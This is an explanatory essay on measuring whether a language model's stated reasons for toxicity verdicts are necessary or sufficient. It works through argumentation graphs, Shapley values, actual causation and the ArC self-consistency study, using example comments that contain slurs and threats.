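In the non-toxic graph, each reason defeats one objection to the verdict. If you delete "it contains no threat", nothing attacks "it may contain a threat", so that objection enters the grounded extension in the first round and defeats the verdict. Deleting either of the other reasons has the same effect. Each reason is therefore necessary, and only all three together are sufficient.

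In the toxic graph, the slur and the threat each attack the presumption of harmlessness. If you delete either one, the other still defeats the presumption, so the verdict changes only if you delete both. The sets {slur} and {threat} are each sufficient and have no reason in common, so neither reason is necessary.

The numerical version of the toxic case follows the same pattern. The verdict has a base score of 0.5, two supporters of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.3. With one supporter removed, DF-QuAD gives a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75. With both removed, only the attacker is left, and the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35.

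| Reasons kept | Final strength | Verdict with a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slur and threat | 0.83 | Toxic |
| Slur only | 0.75 | Toxic |
| Threat only | 0.75 | Toxic |
| Neither | 0.35 | Not toxic |

Each reason is sufficient and neither is necessary, but the pair is necessary in that the verdict requires at least one of them.

In a numerical graph, whether a reason is necessary or sufficient depends on the weights as well as the links. If the two supporters each had a strength of 0.25, the verdict would score 0.57 with both and about 0.48 with one. Each reason would then be necessary and neither would be sufficient, even though the links were unchanged. The same pattern holds for the moderator who adds up points, for whom one mild jibe isn't enough.

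### Why leave-one-out misses redundant reasons

A leave-one-out test on the slur compares the results with and without the slur, keeping the threat in both cases. In the table above, this measures the 0.08 that the slur adds when the threat is present, but misses the 0.40 it adds when there is no threat, which is when the slur matters most.

Deleting a single argument can even show no effect when that argument matters. DF-QuAD's totals saturate, so if both supporters have a strength of 1 and there is no attacker, deleting either one leaves the verdict at 1. Each reason seems to contribute zero, although the two together raised the verdict to 1. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, show that removing single arguments can fail in this way under DF-QuAD but not under quadratic energy.

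Deleting a reason can affect a conclusion differently from weakening it. In one of Kampik and colleagues' graphs, an argument of strength 0.5 supports both sides of a dispute, and the conclusion has a strength of about 0.37. Deleting the argument raises the conclusion's strength to 0.5, which suggests that the argument counts against it. But strengthening the argument also raises the conclusion's strength. Anyone who reports that a reason "counted against" a verdict should say whether they deleted the reason or changed its strength.

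### Testing sets of reasons

The obvious remedy is to remove reasons in groups. Removing the slur and the threat together lowers the verdict by 0.48, three times the sum of the drops from removing each alone. You can't predict a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members, and you can't always predict its direction that way either. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) gives a graph in which two arguments each lower the conclusion's strength when tested alone but raise it when tested as a pair.

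Another remedy is to look for the minimal sufficient sets of reasons. For the earlier comment with a slur, a woman's full name and her street address, these are {slur} and {name, address}. The second set shows that the address is enough for the verdict when combined with the name, which both single-reason tests missed.

To overturn the verdict, you have to remove at least one reason from every minimal sufficient set. Here, that means removing the slur and either the name or the address. This works as long as adding reasons never undoes the verdict. Knowing this would help a user who wants to appeal, since refuting the slur alone would not change the verdict.

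You can find one minimal sufficient set with one test per reason. You delete each reason in turn, leaving it out if the verdict stands and restoring it if the verdict falls. With the slur and the threat, the verdict stands when you delete the slur but falls when you then delete the threat, so you restore the threat and end with {threat}. Had you started with the threat, you would have ended with {slur}, so a single pass doesn't show that the reason it removes was useless. The method also assumes that adding reasons never undoes the verdict.

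So far, a set has counted as sufficient in one particular graph. Ulbricht and Wallner (2021), in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, call a set a strong explanation if the conclusion remains acceptable whichever arguments outside the set you delete. The slur passes this test for the toxic verdict. In the seven-argument graph, E fails it for A, because you could delete C and G and leave F in place. This stricter condition makes the computation harder.

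### Averaging over orders

If you want one number for each reason, you can use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. You add the reasons one at a time, note how much each raises the score, and average that increase over all possible orders.

The two reasons for the toxic verdict can be added in two orders. Whichever reason comes first raises the score from 0.35 to 0.75, a gain of 0.40. The other then raises it to 0.83, a gain of 0.08. Each reason comes first in one order and second in the other, so each has a Shapley value of (0.40 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.24. The two values add up to 0.48, the full effect of the pair.

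Kampik and colleagues also include counterarguments in the averaging. If you do that here, the slur and the threat still get 0.24 each, and the counterargument gets −0.15. These scores add up to 0.33, which is exactly the verdict's rise from 0.5 to 0.83. Averaging guarantees this match, but the effects of removing one argument at a time may not add up to the rise.

Because Shapley values average over the orders in which reasons are added, they can't distinguish two redundant reasons from two necessary ones. Suppose the verdict is yes or no and there are two reasons. If either is enough, the one added first always produces the verdict, and if both are needed, the one added last always does. Each reason comes first half the time and last half the time, so its Shapley value is one half in both cases. Shapley values are useful for dividing credit among reasons, but they don't replace the tests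 for necessity and sufficiency.

### What it costs

A leave-one-out test on n reasons takes n removals. Testing every subset takes up to 2ⁿ evaluations, and computing exact Shapley values generally requires all of them.

| Reasons | Single removals | Pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

The number of evaluations hardly matters for a small graph without loops, because a program can recompute the verdict almost instantly. It matters much more if each evaluation requires another call to a large language model. Most lists of stated reasons are short, though, and with three or four reasons there's little excuse for not testing every subset. For longer lists, testing reasons singly and in pairs will catch two redundant reasons but not three. Averaging each reason's effect over a random sample of the orders in which reasons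 can be added gives approximate Shapley values.

### Actual causes

Deleting a reason to see whether the verdict changes is a version of the but-for test, in which lawyers ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) replaces this test with a definition of *actual cause* adapted from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's work on causality.

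Each argument in the graph has the label "in", "out" or "undecided". An argument is in if all its attackers are out, out if at least one attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. To intervene on one or more arguments, you fix their labels regardless of their attackers and then recompute the other labels.

A set of labels is an actual cause of the verdict's acceptance if it meets three conditions:

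1. The arguments really do have those labels, and the verdict really is in.
2. You can change the labels so that the verdict is no longer in, if necessary while holding some other arguments at the labels they actually have.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Liu and colleagues call the arguments you hold in place *witnesses*. If you allow no witnesses and change only one argument, this is the but-for test. They prove that every but-for cause is also an actual cause, so all three reasons in the non-toxic graph are still actual causes.

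In the toxic graph, by contrast, neither the slur nor the threat is an actual cause alone, but the pair is, because the verdict no longer holds if you switch both to "out". Most people would call the slur a cause, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, accepts that what we ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under this version of the definition. Under the two older versions, the slur alone would count as a cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

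Witnesses earn their keep when one reason pre-empts another. Imagine the comment "I'm going to break your legs. Nice house, by the way." The moderator's rules say to consider veiled threats only if there is no open one. The following graph has the same shape as an example by Liu and colleagues:

- The presumption of harmlessness attacks the verdict "toxic".
- "It contains an open threat" attacks the presumption, and under the moderator's rules it also attacks the veiled-threat argument.
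- "The remark about the house is a veiled threat" attacks the presumption.
- "The remark about the house is a compliment" attacks the veiled-threat argument.
- "He looked up her address" attacks the compliment argument.

The open threat defeats the presumption, so the comment is toxic. If you reject the open threat, the veiled-threat argument is reinstated and defeats the presumption instead. The verdict stays the same, so the open threat made no difference under the but-for test. But when the verdict was reached, the veiled-threat argument was out and the open threat defeated the presumption. If you hold the veiled-threat argument at "out" and then reject the open threat, nothing defeats the presumption and the verdict falls. The open threat is therefore an actual cause of the verdict, but the point about her address is not.

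Borg and Bex's definition also makes the open threat necessary here. Because nothing attacks the open threat, the veiled-threat argument can't belong to any admissible set, so every admissible set containing the verdict contains the open threat. Under simple deletion, the open threat would not be necessary.

Actual causality differs from Borg and Bex's account when the graph contains a loop. Suppose "he's joking" attacks the verdict, "he's joking" and "he means it" attack each other, and "he has bought a ticket to her city" attacks "he's joking". For Borg and Bex, "he means it" and the ticket are each sufficient, so neither is necessary. For Liu and colleagues, the ticket is an actual cause and "he means it" isn't, because the ticket defeats "he's joking" even if "he means it" is removed, while removing the ticket can leave the other two arguments deadlocked and the verdict undecided.

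| Graph | Changes the verdict if deleted alone | Necessary for Borg and Bex | Actual cause for Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur and threat | Neither | Neither | The pair |
| Open and veiled threat | Neither | The open threat | The open threat |
| Joke and plane ticket | The ticket | Neither reason | The ticket |

In the last row, rejecting the ticket leaves the graph with several consistent labellings, and in one of them "he means it" is accepted and the verdict is still in. Liu and colleagues count the ticket as a cause because they require the verdict to fail in at least one labelling. If they required it to fail in all of them, the ticket alone wouldn't qualify. They leave that stricter version for later work and note that their second condition comes from causal models without loops.

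Their method tracks necessity but not sufficiency, as they note, so you would still need a keep-one-in test to learn that the slur was enough. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) instead starts with a definition of cause that puts sufficiency first.

Liu and colleagues haven't yet published an algorithm or worked out how much computation their definition needs. A naive search would need a lot, because it might have to try many choices of witness for every set of reasons. They also haven't extended the definition to numerical graphs, so it can't yet be applied to the verdict that scored 0.83.

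## Asking the model whether its own reasons are enough

A graph makes it easy to test a reason, but someone has to draw it first, and one mislabelled link can spoil the result. Without a graph, you can show the model its own reasons and ask whether they are enough. Mothilal and colleagues do this with Argument-Based Consistency (ArC), published in March 2026 in the *Findings* of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. ArC compares a model's answers with each other, so it tests self-consistency.

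### Informal logic instead of graphs

ArC comes from informal logic, a branch of philosophy that studies how to build and judge arguments in everyday language, and doesn't use Dung's framework. A standard test in informal logic is whether the reasons for a claim are acceptable, relevant to the claim and sufficient to support it. "Acceptable" here means roughly that a reasonable audience would believe the reason, whereas in Dung's framework an argument is acceptable if a set of arguments defends it.

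From these criteria Mothilal and colleagues derive five conditions for an ideal explanation of a toxicity verdict:

- *Non-redundant relevance*: the reasons engage with the comment and don't repeat each other.
- *Internal reliance*: the reasons already use everything in the comment that matters.
- *External reliance*: the reasons already include whatever outside knowledge the verdict needs.
- *Individual sufficiency*: if the verdict is "toxic", each reason is enough on its own.
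- *Individual necessity*: if the verdict is "non-toxic", every reason is needed.

A keep-one-in test checks whether a single reason is sufficient, and a leave-one-out test checks whether it is necessary. The two reliance conditions keep the whole list of reasons, so they test whether the reasons are jointly sufficient.

None of the five tests checks whether a reason is true. Ministral-8B, a small model made by the French company Mistral, judged the sentence "the notion that science is a male endeavor is scientifically sound" to be non-toxic. One of its reasons was that the text makes no generalisations about people based on their gender. A model could pass every test while maintaining a false reason like that. Mothilal and colleagues accept this because they set out to judge an explanation's logic, not its values.

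An earlier version of the paper called the measure Human-Aligned Faithfulness and used the same six scores. Its standard was a rational human reasoning under ideal conditions, who knows everything about the text and understands every prompt. The new name is better because "faithfulness" wrongly suggests that the tests check what produced the verdict.

### Three rounds of questions

In the first round, called Justify, the model receives a prompt to decide whether a text is toxic and then give a numbered list of reasons that are "non-redundant and jointly sufficient to justify your decision". The Indiana Jones list came from this prompt.

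In the second round, Uphold-Reasons, the model receives the text again with its full list of reasons. It is asked in one prompt whether any additional reason "based solely on the TEXT" is required to justify the verdict, and in another whether any additional reason based on outside information is required.

In the third round, Uphold-Stance, a model that called the text toxic sees one of its reasons at a time and answers, "Is any additional reason required to justify why the TEXT is toxic?" A model that called the text non-toxic sees its list of reasons with one missing and answers the matching question.

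| Test | Reasons shown | Answer that counts as consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external reliance | All | No, nothing more is required |
| Individual sufficiency (toxic verdicts) | One | No, nothing more is required |
| Individual necessity (non-toxic verdicts) | All but one | Yes, something more is required |

A toxic comment with four reasons therefore takes seven prompts. Each prompt starts a new conversation and doesn't mention that the model wrote the reasons. This stops a model from defending a reason merely because it is its own. It also means that a model said to be "upholding its own reasons" is approving a list without being told who wrote it.

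ArC never applies both single-reason tests to the same verdict. It doesn't test whether a toxic verdict needs each of its reasons, or whether one reason would be enough for a non-toxic verdict. In the Indiana Jones case, it therefore can't show whether the point about the idiom would have been enough by itself.

### From probabilities to confidence

ArC doesn't simply count the answers. Each score also uses the model's *confidence* in the sentences it wrote. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability p. Mothilal and colleagues combine these into an uncertainty U and turn it into a confidence C between 0 and 1:

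U = w₁ × (−log p₁) + w₂ × (−log p₂) + …

C = e^(−U)

The weights w add up to 1, so C is a weighted average of the token probabilities. A token gets a bigger weight if deleting it changes the meaning of the sentence more, as measured by a small separate model that scores how similar two texts are.

C measures how predictable the wording was, which can differ a lot from how sure the model was of its answer. Suppose a model choosing between "No" and "Yes" gives "No" a probability of 0.55. The rest of its sentence mostly copies the prompt, and each token there has a probability of 0.99. If "No" carries 30% of the weight, U is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 0.19, and C is about 0.83. The answer therefore counts as confident even though the model was almost evenly split between "No" and "Yes".

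### The six scores

Four of the scores concern the list as a whole:

- *Strength of Support* is the average over the reasons of 0.8 × confidence + 0.2 × similarity to the comment.
- *Diversity in Support* takes each pair of reasons, multiplies how different they are by their average confidence, and averages the results.
- *Unused Internal Information* looks at any new reasons the model adds when asked about the text. It averages their confidence and how much they differ from the original reasons, so a low score is better.
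- *Unused External Information* does the same for new reasons from outside the text.

Difference in meaning is only a rough guide to redundancy. The Indiana Jones list scored 0.36 for diversity, above the median, even though two of its three items rely on the Nazis being the villains. The measure does catch more obvious repetition. The smallest Llama model's three reasons for calling a joke about Chinese cyclists toxic were all about stereotyping, and they scored 0.18.

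The other two scores belong to the single-reason tests. *Reason Sufficiency* is

RS = w × C × (1 − I)

C is the model's confidence in its decision. The weight w is 1 if the model rates the reason as enough, 0.5 if doubtful and 0.1 if not enough. I measures how informative the model's new reasons are. Each new reason's score is the average of its confidence and how much it differs from the original reasons left out of the prompt. I is the average of these scores, or 0 if the model adds no new reasons.

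For Llama-8B, the first part of the score, w × C, averaged 0.606 across all five datasets, and the informativeness of its new reasons averaged 0.425. Combining these averages gives 0.606 × (1 − 0.425), or about 0.35. Its actual average score was 0.363. The two figures differ because multiplying two averages isn't the same as averaging the products. The extra reasons lowered its score by about 40%.

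*Reason Necessity* is

RN = w × C × J

Here the model gets full weight for saying that something more is required, and J is high if it then supplies the missing reason. For each new reason, you average two numbers. The first is the model's confidence in the new reason. The second is the new reason's similarity to the missing one, multiplied by the model's original confidence in the missing one.

You can't compare RS and RN directly, because answers that are perfect by ArC's standards can score differently on each. If every confidence is 0.8, a model that labels one toxic reason as enough and adds no others gets an RS of 0.8. A model that marks a non-toxic list as incomplete and restores the missing reason word for word gets an RN of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

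### What the four models answered

Mothilal and colleagues took 1,024 texts from each of five datasets: Civil Comments (online comments), HateXplain (social media posts), RealToxicityPrompts (human writing with a model's continuation), Implicit Toxicity (human messages with a model's replies) and ToxiGen (texts written by GPT-3). They tested Ministral-8B and Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

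The plain percentages are easier to interpret than the scores. The ranges below run from each model's lowest dataset to its highest.

| Model | Full list is enough (text only) | Full list is enough (outside information) | One toxic reason is enough | Non-toxic list with one reason missing is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 18–41% | 13–45% | 1–3% | 5–7% |
| Llama-8B | 46–62% | 34–67% | 73–81% | 12–28% |
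| Llama-70B | 89–98% | 90–95% | 8–30% | 1–9% |
| Ministral-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 44–73% |

A perfectly consistent model, as ArC defines it, would score 100% in every column. No model comes close in both of the last two.

Ministral-8B has by far the best figures for necessity, with the highest average RN of the four (0.297), but a program that always answered "yes, more reasons are needed" would do better. The model gave that answer almost regardless of the input. Given its own full lists, it rated them sufficient only three times in the whole study. In the leave-one-out test, between 27 and 56% of its answers didn't address the question, and all the others were that more reasons were needed.

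Many of the small models' bad results come from failing to answer the question. When Ministral-8B was shown its reasons for the sentence about science and men, it replied that the text was not toxic and added a fourth reason, but didn't say whether an additional reason was required. Between 60 and 75% of Llama-3B's answers in the keep-one-in test were irrelevant in this way. These models may have been able to judge sufficiency, but the test didn't show whether they could. Yet Llama-3B scored higher than Llama-8B on Strength of Support in every dataset, which suggests that the score has little to do with understanding.

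Llama-70B's results are the most interesting because it always answered the question. It answered that its full list of reasons was enough, but that a single reason for a toxic verdict usually wasn't. For non-toxic verdicts, it nearly always answered that the list was still enough with one reason removed. Mothilal and colleagues count the last two results as failures, but they could also reflect a coherent standard in which reasons for toxicity add up and reasons for non-toxicity are redundant. Or the model might judge a list by its length, accepting several reasons and rejecting one. Running each test on both kinds of verdict would distinguish these explanations. If Llama-70B also rejected single reasons for non-toxic verdicts, length would be the likelier explanation.

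Llama-8B's answers are harder to defend. On HateXplain it called a single reason enough 81% of the time, but called its full list enough only 46% of the time when asked about the text, and 67% when asked about outside information. If one reason is enough, a list that contains it should be enough too, however toxicity is defined. The mix of verdicts can't explain the gap, since Llama-8B called 975 of these texts toxic and only 10 non-toxic. The full-list prompts are worded slightly differently, which may account for part of the gap, but that would mean the model's answer depends on a phrase that shouldn't matter.

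Llama-8B also misjudged its reasons for calling a comment from Civil Comments toxic. The comment calls a businessman a "bastard" who "should be drawn and quartered", then complains that a spouse is about to lose a pension. The model gave four reasons. The first was the profanity and the violent phrase, which it judged to require another reason, for an RS of 0.04. The third was that losing a pension can evoke frustration and anxiety, and that the tone blames the businessman. It judged this one to be enough, for an RS of 0.80. Under any policy on toxic comments, the first reason should have scored higher than the third.

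### What the questions measure

Every prompt after the first round begins by stating the verdict, for example "Given below is a toxic TEXT". The prompts therefore test whether the model endorses the reason as a justification for a verdict it has to take as given. Because the model never decides again whether the text is toxic, they can't show whether its verdict would have changed. Of the three questions at the start, they address the one about standing by a reason, not the one about influence.

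Labels in a prompt can also bias a model's judgement towards them. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw three past cases before deciding on a request. Changing only the recorded outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised a DeepSeek model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Four of the seven models shifted towards the labels, though the researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5. Those labels belonged to other cases, so this is only indirect evidence about ArC, but a prompt that states the verdict may also make a model less likely to say that the reasons for it are poor.

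Each prompt also includes the whole text. Deleting an argument from a graph removes it completely, but removing "it contains a slur" from the list of reasons leaves the slur in the comment. The model can still read the slur and supply the missing reason itself, without detecting that the list is incomplete. This may help explain why Llama-70B so rarely indicated that a reason was missing when the researchers had left one out.

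Mothilal and colleagues answer some of these objections. They avoid editing the comments because it's hard to remove what makes a text toxic without leaving nonsense behind, and the toxicity may not lie in particular words. In the earlier version, they acknowledge that the process in a model's weights can differ from the one its explanation describes. They argue that this doesn't directly apply to their measure, because they compare explanations with ideal reasoning and don't claim to reconstruct how the model reached its verdict. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't support their stronger conclusion that the models' "reasoning about toxicity breaks down", because a model could reason well about a comment and still give a bad answer to a strange question about its reasons.

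The question "Is any additional reason required to justify why the TEXT is toxic?" is ambiguous. It could mean "Would the verdict be unjustified without another reason?" or "Does a proper explanation need another reason?" If a comment contains a slur and a threat, a careful person shown only the slur might answer no to the first and yes to the second. Mothilal and colleagues notice a similar problem in the pension example, where they say the model confuses establishing a justification with strengthening one. Their wording does little to prevent this. But the ambiguity can't explain Llama-70B's answers in both tests, because a model that interpreted the question the second way should have answered yes when a reason was missing from a non-toxic list.

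The prompt then instructs the model to "provide any additional reason(s) you have identified". A model that answers "No, nothing more is required" and then lists a few further points is following the prompt, but each confident new point still lowers its RS. Llama-70B once answered that no additional reason was required, then listed four that "could be considered". This instruction could account for much of Llama-8B's drop from 0.606 to 0.363.

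Asking a question in yes/no form can itself change a model's answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts in different forms. The models included the two that Mothilal and colleagues call Llama-8B and Llama-70B. Given a neutral choice between two options in English, Llama-8B picked the second option 14% of the time. Asked a yes/no question instead, it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 41% of the time. For Llama-70B, the figure rose from 48% to 63%.

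Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts suggest that they lean towards rejecting whatever claim they are asked about. When the question was "Do you disagree…?", all five models answered "yes" more often than they had picked the matching option in the neutral version. In ArC, either tendency would produce more "no" answers, which would raise the percentages for full lists and single toxic reasons and lower those for necessity.

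Llama-8B's high sufficiency and low necessity fit that pattern. Llama-70B's low figure for single toxic reasons doesn't, so a lean towards "no" can't explain all the results. A test could check for this lean by also asking "Is this reason enough?" and counting a reason as upheld only if the model answers yes to this and no to the original question.

### Must one toxic reason be enough?

Reason Sufficiency depends on the premise that each reason for a toxic verdict should be enough by itself. Mothilal and colleagues agree that toxicity comes in degrees, but they want a low threshold because one toxic element is enough to cause harm.

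This is convincing when each reason names a real violation. A racial slur doesn't become acceptable because the rest of the comment is polite. But models also list reasons that aren't violations. Llama-8B's fourth reason in the pension example was that losing faith in everything conveys hopelessness and despair, and no sensible moderator would remove a comment for that alone. A model that answered this way would be right, but its RS would be at most 0.1. The opposite error occurs with the pension reason, where a bad answer received a high RS of 0.80.

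Several weak reasons may also justify a verdict together when none is enough alone. Where a dataset gave probabilities of toxicity, Mothilal and colleagues picked some texts that scored above 0.75 and others between 0.5 and 0.6. Verdicts on the second, borderline group are the most likely to rest on several mild faults. A moderator who adds up points could consistently say that no single fault is enough and still call the comment toxic because of all of them, yet their RS would be low. RS therefore depends both on whether the model's answers are consistent and on whether its threshold matches that of Mothilal and colleagues.

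They make matters worse in their first prompt by asking for reasons that are non-redundant and jointly sufficient. They use "non-redundant" to mean that the reasons shouldn't repeat each other, which is what the diversity score measures. In the logical sense, though, it means that no reason on the list can be dispensable. If a slur and a threat were each enough for the verdict, the model should then give only one of them. A model that took the instruction this way would list several reasons only if they were all needed. It would later say, correctly, that one of them wasn't enough, and would fail the sufficiency test because it had followed the prompt.

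The same reading supports the necessity test. If the model listed only necessary reasons for a non-toxic verdict, it should detect when one is missing, but Llama-70B hardly ever did. Its necessity results are therefore stronger evidence of inconsistency than its sufficiency results, at least if it interpreted the instruction literally.

In some fields the rules settle whether one reason is enough. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies explanations of denied requests, including applications for public housing in the United States. A family can't be admitted if it has net assets over $100,000 or owns a home that would suit it. When both are true, each is sufficient for the denial, so a keep-one-in question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's view of where the threshold should be.

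Arunkumar V also found that a model's judgment of an explanation depends on what it is asked. If an explanation mentions only the assets, a family could bring them under the limit, apply again and be refused because of the home. Language models asked whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly all such explanations, but a strong model asked whether acting on the explanation would work spotted the failures. A question about a consequence may be easier to answer reliably than one about whether more reasons are "required". For toxicity, you could ask whether the comment should stay up if every other objection to it were mistaken.

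### Small samples and sanity checks

Mothilal and colleagues chose mostly toxic texts, so they had few non-toxic verdicts for testing necessity. Ministral-8B's RN of 0.240 on HateXplain comes from two texts. Llama-8B's scores come from 10 texts on HateXplain and 19 on ToxiGen. The largest sample was 442 texts, for Llama-3B on RealToxicityPrompts. Each text yields one answer per reason, but answers about the same text aren't independent, so two texts are still very little evidence.

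Some of the other scores have a selection problem. Llama-70B has the worst scores for unused information, at 0.62 to 0.66 for the internal kind, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 for the other models. But you can compute this score only when a model adds new reasons, which Llama-70B rarely did. On RealToxicityPrompts, its score for unused internal information comes from only 12 of 1,024 texts, and its score for unused external information comes from 9. Llama-70B had nothing to add more often than the other models did, and it looks worst because the score ignores those cases. Mothilal and colleagues point this out themselves.

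They also sampled the answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6) and measured confidence from a single answer to each prompt. Without repeats, it's hard to say how often a model would contradict itself if asked the same question twice. Some of the apparent disagreement between rounds could come from this randomness.

To check that the scores make sense, Mothilal and colleagues altered some of the reasons and recomputed them. They report each change in score with Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations.

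| Score | What they changed | Effect | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused internal information | Removed 25% of the new reasons, choosing confident and distinctive ones | 4% lower | 0.58 |
| Unused external information | The same | 3% lower | 0.43 |
| Reason Sufficiency | Removed 25% of the new reasons at random | 7% higher | 0.40 |
| Reason Sufficiency | Replaced some new reasons with repeats of the original ones | 9% higher | 0.54 |
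| Reason Necessity | Replaced 25% of the new reasons with reasons from other texts | 19% lower | 2.23 |

All the scores moved in the expected direction, but largely because of how the formulas work. RS includes a deduction for informative new reasons, so removing those reasons is bound to raise the score. The checks for RS and RN also covered only cases where the model had given the desired decision. When the model had wrongly called a reason insufficient, changing the new reasons made no significant difference to RS, because the weight of 0.1 had already brought the score close to zero.

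These checks can't show that a higher score means a better explanation. Showing that would require explanations that people had already graded for consistency, and Mothilal and colleagues noted in the earlier version of their paper that no such benchmark existed.

### Letting someone else read the reasons

You can also test whether a list of reasons is jointly sufficient without asking the model that wrote it. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models judged how persuasive an image was and explained their decisions. A second model, GPT-5, read each explanation and judged whether the decision could be derived from it. Three people did the same for a sample and agreed almost perfectly with each other. GPT-5 matched their majority view 99.6% of the time, giving equal weight to cases where the decision could be derived and cases where it couldn't.

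*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that compare two responses and say which is better, hides even more from the reader. People read only the model's explanation, without the original instruction or either response, and had to work out which response the model preferred. This avoids two weaknesses of ArC, because the reader doesn't know the verdict in advance and can't fill gaps in the reasons by looking at the text. For a keep-one-in test, you could show a reader one reason without the comment it refers to and ask which verdict it supports.

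*PRIMEAPE* also shows that agreement between a model's reasons and its verdict proves little, because most of the models' mistakes came with reasons that supported them. When a model's verdict disagreed with the human label, a program that infers what a text implies classified 65.8% of the explanations as supporting the model's verdict. Human readers put the share higher.

### Newer models

All four models in the ArC study date from 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on newer ones, although Mothilal and colleagues released the code in February 2026 as *ArC* (2026). You can't compute the scores for a model whose maker keeps its token probabilities private, but anyone could calculate the percentages for any model from its answers alone.

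The denied-requests study gives some reason to expect better results today. It covered 20 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. When several reasons applied, the five strongest models gave explanations that a person could act on successfully 92 to 99% of the time. Across 15 of the models, success closely followed a general capability index. However, the models were explaining a decision after being given the exact rules, and nobody asked them afterwards whether one of their reasons would have been enough.

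## Changing the part of the input that a reason names

ArC never edits the comment, and it gives the model the verdict in advance. To test whether the verdict depended on a reason, you have to change what the reason refers to and have the model produce a new verdict.

Suppose a model labels a comment toxic and gives two reasons, that it contains a slur and that it contains a threat. To test whether the slur was necessary, you delete or replace it and submit the edited comment in a new conversation. If the verdict changes to "non-toxic", the slur was necessary. To test whether it was sufficient, you keep the slur, blank out the rest and see whether the verdict is still "toxic". These are the leave-one-out and keep-one-in tests applied to the comment instead of the list of reasons. With the slur removed, the model can no longer infer the missing reason from the comment, as it could in ArC.

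Redundant reasons cause the same problem as before. If the threat is enough by itself to produce the verdict, deleting the slur doesn't change the verdict, so you need either both tests or edits that remove several parts of the input at once.

### Turning a reason into an edit

The reason "It contains a slur" points to a specific word, but many reasons don't. In the Indiana Jones example, one reason was that the line about kicking ass is a common idiom. If you delete the line, you remove the reason but also the only thing in the sentence that looked violent, so the verdict will stay non-toxic and the reason will seem unnecessary. A better edit replaces the idiom with literal violence, for instance by having Jones set out to break as many legs as he can.

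A reason like "it contains no threat" names something absent, so you test it by adding a threat rather than deleting text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes an insertion test in which the explanation should mention the inserted text if and only if the insertion changed the decision. If adding a threat changes the verdict from "not toxic" to "toxic", the absence of a threat was necessary for the original verdict. For the keep-one-in version, which tests sufficiency, you would add a slur and an insult but no threat. A competent model will call that comment toxic, which shows that the absence of a threat wasn't sufficient for a "not toxic" verdict.

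One edit and one answer aren't enough to test a reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. You therefore need to repeat each test and compare how often the verdict changes with how often it changes when you resubmit the original input or make an edit that shouldn't matter.

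### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

When answers vary, necessity and sufficiency become probabilities. González and Nori's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) match the definitions in Tian and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). For a factor x and an outcome y, PN is the probability that y would not have happened without x, given that both happened. PS is the probability that y would have happened with x, given that neither happened. Tian and Pearl also define the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), which is the probability that y would happen with x and would not happen without it.

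The three are related by

PNS = P(x and y) × PN + P(neither x nor y) × PS

In the divisibility example, x is "divisible by 3" and y is "divisible by 6". One number in six has both properties and two in three have neither, so PNS is 1/6 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. This is correct because divisibility by 3 determines divisibility by 6 exactly when the number is even, and half of all numbers are even.

Tian and Pearl were mainly interested in cases such as disease, where you can't observe the same person both with and without an exposure. Much of their paper derives bounds on the probabilities from data about groups of people. For example, if an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease and nothing else explains the difference in risk, PN is above one half. Courts have often held an exposure responsible when it more than doubles the risk. Language models are easier to study because you can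 submit the same comment with and without the slur.

PS differs slightly from what a keep-one-in test measures. For PS, you add a slur to a harmless comment, whereas for the keep-one-in test, you remove everything except the slur from a toxic comment. The results can differ when context matters. If you add a slur to a passage about the history of the word, the verdict may well stay non-toxic, but the slur alone will probably be judged toxic. Studies often use the name "sufficiency" for the keep-one-in version.

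### Early tests on highlighted words

Researchers ran these tests on text classifiers before they ran them on chatbots. The classifiers didn't write reasons. Instead, a method highlighted the words that supposedly mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for such highlights, both of which use the probability that the classifier gives to its original label:

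comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the highlights

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with the highlights alone

Suppose a classifier gives "toxic" a probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.40 without the highlighted words and to 0.90 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. Confusingly, a good set of highlights has a low sufficiency score, because the score measures how much the probability drops when only the highlights are kept.

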